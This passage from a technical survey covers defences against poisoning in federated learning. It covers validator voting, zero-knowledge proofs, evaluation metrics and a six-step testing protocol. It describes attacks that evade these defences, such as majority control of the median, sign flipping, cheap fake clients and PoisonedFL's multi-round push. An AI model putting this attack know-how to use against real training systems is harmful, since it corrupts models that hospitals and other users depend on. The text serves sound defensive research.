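Increasing the number of malicious clients from four to 11 out of 20 reduced accuracy under Gaussian noise only from 77.2% to 73.1%. Each attacker's noise was different, so the attackers did not pull the median in a common direction, and their large norms still revealed them.

Sign flipping was much more damaging because it pushes all the poisoned updates in a similar direction. With eight malicious clients, accuracy was 77.6% and the false rejection rate was 11%. With ten, accuracy fell to 13.2% and the false rejection rate rose to 96%. VBFL and LBFL also failed with ten malicious clients, with accuracies of 18.6% and 4.7%.

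Once attackers form a majority of a validator's comparison group, they control the median, and honest updates appear to point the wrong way. An honest validator then votes against honest clients. Anyone who repeats the calculation from public evidence will confirm the vote, because this checks only that the validator followed the rule, not that the rule gave the right answer. Larger committees did not help because they contained the same proportion of attackers.

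### Making tests on data verifiable

Size and direction tests are easy to check but miss most informed attacks, so a designer may still want validators to test models on data. One option is to give them all the same data, as in DICE, where the organisation that wants the model supplies a validation dataset. Honest validators who run the same calculation get the same result, so any disagreement shows that someone is wrong. A randomly drawn committee then repeats the disputed task and votes on the answer.

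DICE also makes copying harder. Each validator first publishes two hashes, one of its result and one of the result combined with its blockchain address. A copier can repeat another validator's first hash, but it needs the full result to calculate the second hash for its own address. Validators reveal their full results only after the system has settled on an answer.

This approach needs someone to supply suitable labelled data, which hospitals may be unable to share. As with the shared judge in FIDELIS, repeating the same test adds little evidence about the update. Clients with larger stakes are more likely to join committees and can expect more votes, so a rich attacker could buy influence.

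Zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs, could let validators keep their data private. *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025) uses them to prove that a model's loss on a client's data is below a threshold. A validator could use such a proof to support a vote for an update, but a vote against it would need a proof that the loss was above the threshold.

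In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), the client that trained a model commits to the model and a private batch of test data before proving the result, so it cannot change either afterwards. The paper's reasons for using private test data are that they are more varied and that repeatedly adjusting models to a public test set can leak information about the training data.

The proof prevents a validator from misreporting its result, but other clients still have to trust its choice of data. A bad-mouther could commit to mislabelled images and prove that an honest client's model performs badly on them. A validator vouching for an accomplice could choose examples on which the poisoned model does well.

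## Testing the defence before relying on it

Most of the evidence for voting defences comes from their designers, who also chose the data, the attacks and the measures. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences of all kinds and found that these choices often make the defence look better than it is. About 30% of the papers tested only on handwritten digits, a task so easy that the model may withstand an attack without a defence. Around half gave clients IID data, about 40% relied on simple attacks such as label flipping, and only 4% reported how well the model worked for individual clients. Anyone planning to rely on a defence should therefore test it again, on data and attacks similar to those they expect.

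### What to measure

Overall accuracy is the usual measure, but it can stay high when a defence has failed. In one of FedCmp's tests, the server accepted every poisoned update, but the attack was so weak that the digit-recognition model still reached 97% accuracy. Attackers who plant a backdoor keep accuracy high so that nobody notices.

An attack on a single class also has little effect on overall accuracy. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, simulated attackers who wanted a model to read 4s as 7s. They tracked overall accuracy, accuracy on the other nine digits, and the share of 4s that the model read as 7s. About a tenth of the digits are 4s, so even if the model misread every 4, overall accuracy would fall by only about ten percentage points. For a class that makes up 1% of the test data, the loss would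 be one point.

A test should therefore report at least the following:

- the false rejection rate and missed attack rate over all updates
- the same two rates for each client
- the backdoor's success rate on inputs that contain the trigger
- accuracy for each class and each client, especially for rare classes

If the defence weights updates instead of excluding them, the malicious clients' share of the total weight is a more useful measure than the missed attack rate.

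A high detection rate can be misleading too. Suppose a rule catches 95% of poisoned updates and wrongly rejects 10% of honest ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 updates.

| Malicious share | Poisoned updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Honest share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190 | 80 | 30% |
| 10% | 95 | 90 | 49% |
| 2% | 19 | 98 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 100 | 99% |

The rule is equally good at telling updates apart in every row. Honest clients dominate the rejections in the lower rows simply because there are so many of them. If $s$ is the malicious share, $r$ the false rejection rate and $d$ the missed attack rate, then

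$$\text{honest share of rejections} = \frac{r(1-s)}{r(1-s) + (1-d)s}$$

When 2% of clients are malicious, most rejected updates are poisoned only if the false rejection rate is below 1.9%. The rule in the example judges 90% of all updates correctly, but a server that accepted every update would judge about 98% correctly.

### How many malicious clients to simulate

Estimates of the share of clients that are realistically malicious range from 0.01% to 20% or more. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) give the lowest in *Back to the Drawing Board*, a study of production systems written partly by researchers at Google. They argue that an attacker could corrupt the data of at most about 0.1% of the clients in a large system. They put the limit for model poisoning at about 0.01%, because altering updates requires breaking into each device.

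The argument is mainly about cost. Earlier papers assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious when testing attacks, and up to 50% when testing defences. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones, which would cost over $6 billion at the study's price of about $25 per phone. An attacker with that much access could also make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

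With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning by 0.01% lowered it to 82.9%. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, although the same model poisoning lowered accuracy by ten percentage points on FEMNIST. With 1% of clients malicious, existing robust rules lost less than one point of accuracy in most settings. The study covers only untargeted poisoning, so it does not show that backdoors are harmless at these shares of malicious clients.

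It also assumes that the operator can keep out fake accounts. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, think this is too optimistic, because an attacker can simulate many phones on a laptop. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates that an attacker pays about $1 for each fake client and $100 for each real device taken over. In a system with 3,400 honest clients and norm clipping, adding 850 fake clients (20% of the total) cost $850 and lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. A 5% share of fake clients cost $179 and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while taking over 5% of the real devices (170) cost $17,000 and lowered it by 3 points.

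The realistic share of malicious clients therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to register. For a large system with strong identity checks, 0.1% and 1% are sensible shares to test. If anyone can join, the tests should go up to at least 20%. Chen and colleagues recommend testing 1% to 10%, which lies between these cases. In a group of ten hospitals, one malicious hospital is already 10%, so any test that includes an attacker has to start at that level. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such small groups, whose members have contracts and professionally maintained software.

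Increasing the share of malicious clients until the defence fails is also useful, because it shows how much margin the defence has. If only 1% of clients are malicious and the server picks ten per round, about 90% of rounds will have no attacker, so the defence's effect on honest clients will matter in far more rounds than its ability to catch poisoned updates.

### Six tests in order

The tests below are ordered from least to most effort, so a defence that fails early can be dropped or changed before anyone designs a special attack for it. Each test should use realistically uneven data and several random starts, and should include plain averaging and norm clipping for comparison. The limits in the last column are starting points, and the designer should settle them before seeing any results.

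| Test | What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No attackers | Accuracy by class and client; false rejection rate for each client | The defence costs more accuracy than the expected attack would, or keeps excluding the same honest clients |
| 2. Crude attacks | Accuracy and both error rates | Accuracy drops noticeably, or norm clipping protects the model equally well |
| 3. Informed attacks | The same, until the end of training | The defence prevents less than half of the accuracy loss seen with plain averaging |
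| 4. Backdoors | Success rate during the attack and after it stops | The trigger works noticeably more often than on a model trained without attackers |
| 5. Attacks on the votes | Both error rates as the number of liars grows; penalties for honest voters | With the planned number of liars, either error rate is higher than the quorum was supposed to allow |
| 6. An attacker who knows the scheme | All of the above | The attacker breaks any of the earlier limits |

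When tested without attackers, some defences do more harm than an attack would. Zhang and colleagues compared *EnCAgg* with seven other methods on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 82.0% accuracy and trimmed mean reached 81.2%, but the coordinate median reached only 62.1%.

Tests with crude attacks should include Gaussian noise, sign flipping, label flipping and scaling. These attacks are worth running because they can do more damage than sophisticated ones. In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, sign flipping lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71% to 54%, while the more sophisticated Min-Max attack lowered it to 66%. But passing these tests is only weak evidence that the defence will stop attackers who try to blend in.

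**Informed attacks.** Before testing the defence against "a little is enough" (LIE), Min-Max or Fang, the designer should check that the attack damages a model trained with plain averaging. If it does not, good accuracy under the defence is no evidence that the defence works. The same attack can vary greatly in strength between experiments. In the benchmark, LIE lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about one point, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a default strength setting that needed adjusting by hand. In the EnCAgg experiments, LIE attacks by 10% of clients reduced accuracy under plain averaging from 82% to 37%.

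The backdoor success rate should count only inputs outside the attacker's chosen class, because otherwise correct answers would look like successful attacks. The test needs both a natural trigger, such as a striped background, and an artificial pattern. One attacker should add a weak backdoor gradually over many rounds, a case that CrowdGuard's experiments left out. Training should then continue with only honest clients to see whether the backdoor fades.

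The tests should include validators who lie about updates. These validators should bad-mouth honest updates, vouch for poisoned ones, and copy other votes, first alone and then alongside clients who send poison. The combined test matters because removing liars can give the remaining poisoners a larger share, as happened with PoCQ. Some liars should lie about only one or two updates, since a voter who rejects everyone is easy to catch. Some honest validators should also fail to reply, to test the rule for missing votes.

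The defence should be tested against an attacker who knows the scheme. Many papers report a test against an "adaptive" attacker, but *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) notes that they define the term differently, which makes their results hard to compare. The designer should therefore write down what the attacker knows, including the quorum, the validators' test, the honest updates and any data similar to the validators' own. The attacker should try to exploit the weakest part of the vote. Someone other than the designer should run the test, because FRL's designers overlooked the attack on close contests. A pass shows only that the tester found no successful attack.

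### Attacks that build up or change over time

Most attacks in published tests treat each round separately, but the effects of poisoned updates can add up across rounds. Xie and colleagues noticed that earlier attacks partly undo their own damage. Under the Fang attack, more than 40% of the parameters in a poisoned update changed direction from one round to the next late in training. If a defence also weakens such an attack in each round, the attack does little lasting damage.

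The PoisonedFL attack keeps pushing the model in the same direction and adjusts the strength of the push according to how well it has worked so far. The attackers see the global model but none of the honest clients' updates or data, and they do not know which defence the server uses. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, where random guessing would give 10%. The middle column shows accuracy under the most harmful of seven earlier attacks, five of which had access to every honest update.

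| Defence | No attack | Worst earlier attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 65.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Coordinate median | 65.5% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 65.3% | 55.0% | 10.0% |
| FLTrust | 65.2% | 53.5% | 11.2% |
| FLAME | 62.5% | 56.7% | 19.9% |
| FLCert | 62.1% | 38.4% | 10.0% |

With only 60 fake clients, the attack broke every defence tested except Multi-Krum and FLAME. Xie and colleagues then tried to detect the fake clients by how little the direction of their updates changed between rounds. This worked against the original attack but not against a slightly more varied one.

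FLCert is the only defence in the table that uses votes. The result is consistent with its guarantee, because with ten groups even a unanimous prediction is certain to withstand only four malicious clients, and 240 fake clients would put about 24 in each group. But the result does show that voting gives no special protection once attackers are in every group.

The experiments did not include sign votes or validators, but both could have the same weakness. A sign vote limits how far a parameter moves in one round, but attackers who win the same close vote every round can still move it a long way. Validators who compare a new model only with the previous one could approve a long series of small changes that each look normal. The designer should therefore test the defence against this attack over the whole of training, and have validators also compare the current model with a much older one.

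Attackers can also change their behaviour from round to round. In *EnCAgg*, each malicious client decides independently each round whether to send a poisoned update or an honest one. A server that always removes the same number of updates will therefore discard honest ones when few clients attack and miss poisoned ones when many do.

With 10% of clients malicious, LIE attackers that changed their behaviour between rounds lowered FLTrust's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.6% to 56.5%. Krum stayed at about 73%, and EnCAgg at about 81%. With 60% malicious, EnCAgg still reached 80.7%, while the seven other methods all fell to about 20% or less. EnCAgg has an advantage because the server knows that at least two clients are honest. The experiments don't show how much of the damage came from the changing behaviour, because they didn't test the same attackers poisoning every round. A good test would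 run both versions and measure the false rejection rate separately for rounds with and without poison.

### How norm, similarity and voting defences compare

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is the broadest comparison of defences under the same conditions. It tests 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets, with two training methods and both IID and non-IID data, giving 2,040 settings. The next table gives averages over the training methods and types of data. Model poisoning covers eight attacks that aim to lower accuracy, and the last two columns cover seven targeted attacks, mostly backdoors.

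| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning: digits | CIFAR-10 | Targeted attack success: digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Coordinate median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
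| AUROR | 73.8% | 55.8% | 42.1% | 26.5% |

No defence was best on every measure. FLTrust protected accuracy best on both datasets, but almost half of the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded. Multi-Krum was best at stopping those attacks, but under model poisoning it did worse than plain averaging on handwritten digits. Norm clipping helped protect accuracy but did very little against targeted attacks. FLAME, which combines similarity and norm limits, did reasonably well in all four columns.

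The defences also differed in how well they withstood more attackers. When the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 48% in tests on handwritten digits, average accuracy under model poisoning fell by about 1% with FLTrust and about 35% with Krum.

The benchmark has two limitations for anyone choosing a voting defence. It reports accuracy and attack success but not how many honest updates each defence rejected. More importantly, none of its 17 defences has clients vote. The closest is AUROR, where the server does the counting. It protected accuracy on CIFAR-10 slightly less well than plain averaging did.

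Shejwalkar and colleagues compare the accuracy of two kinds of vote, but without an attack. With 1,000 clients and non-IID CIFAR-10 data, plain averaging and norm clipping both reached 86.6%, and Multi-Krum reached 86.2%. A vote between separately trained models reached 74.2%, and a majority vote on signs reached only 35.1%. Mozaffari and colleagues got 79.1% from the sign vote, also with 1,000 clients. The sign vote was less accurate than plain averaging in both studies, but the size of the gap evidently depends a great deal on the data and training settings.

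In the comparisons from 2026, *EnCAgg* adds newer clustering methods but no defence in which clients vote, and *PoCQ* compares its scheme with two others that also rely on validators. The direct evidence on how validators' votes compare with norm and similarity limits therefore still comes from the designers of voting schemes, as in the CrowdGuard experiments. Until there is an independent benchmark, anyone considering a voting scheme should run the same six tests on FLAME or Multi-Krum, and on FLTrust if the server has trusted data.
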